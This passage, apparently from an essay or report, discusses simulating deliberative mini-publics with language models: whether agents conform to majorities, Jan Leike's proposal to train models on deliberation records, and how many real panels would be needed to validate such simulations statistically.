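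This could be because Ko and colleagues' agents faced several opponents on a factual question, while Jang and colleagues' agents faced a single argument about a policy. People also conform to majorities, so a realistic representative might sometimes do the same. But neither experiment gives reason to think that an agent yields when its own citizen would. Anyone who could enter many agents into a discussion might also use them to sway the others, so a company could gain influence beyond the ballots it controls directly.

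### Training models on real mini-publics

In 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed "simulated deliberative democracy". Mini-publics would deliberate on difficult questions about values, and developers would train a language model on records of their deliberations. The model could then simulate how a mini-public would deliberate on new questions.

If the proposal's mini-publics are random samples, the training data would reflect the considered views of a cross-section of the public, and nobody would need to model every citizen. The model would learn both what panel members think and how panels reach decisions, so it would combine representation and aggregation. If a simulated panel reached the wrong decision, an auditor might not be able to tell which of the two had failed.

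Some evidence suggests that models can apply what they learn to new questions. Bakker and colleagues held back entire topics from training, and their system did about as well on those as on familiar ones. The models that Jarrett and colleagues trained could write useful critiques for new people on new questions. But these tests measured how people respond to a particular text, not what they would conclude after a full deliberation.

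To validate the proposal, researchers would need real mini-publics on questions absent from the training data, preferably held after training ended so that the model could not have learned the results. They would record each member's views before and after deliberation. The simulation would then have to predict the final views better than the members' original answers do, and better than the model's default position does.

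Real panels differ from one another, so a simulation can't practically be expected to match a mini-public's result more closely than a second mini-public on the same question would. If 60% of the population would support a proposal after deliberating, the difference in support between two random panels of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. It would be larger if the members of each panel influenced one another. Researchers would therefore need many questions to learn whether a simulation was as good as another panel.

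None of the studies described here provides this evidence. The South Korean comparison comes closest, but it covers only one poll, and its agents had no special training on deliberations. The organisers also did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals. Future mini-publics could allow better tests by publishing anonymous answers from every stage, with their members' consent.

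A city that adopted simulated mini-publics could keep checking them by giving a random selection of questions to real ones. This would be slow, because each real panel would test only one simulated decision. If ten real panels all agreed with the simulations, the city could be 95% confident only that the simulations were wrong on no more than about a quarter of all questions. To lower that limit to 5%, about 60 real panels would all have to agree with the simulations.
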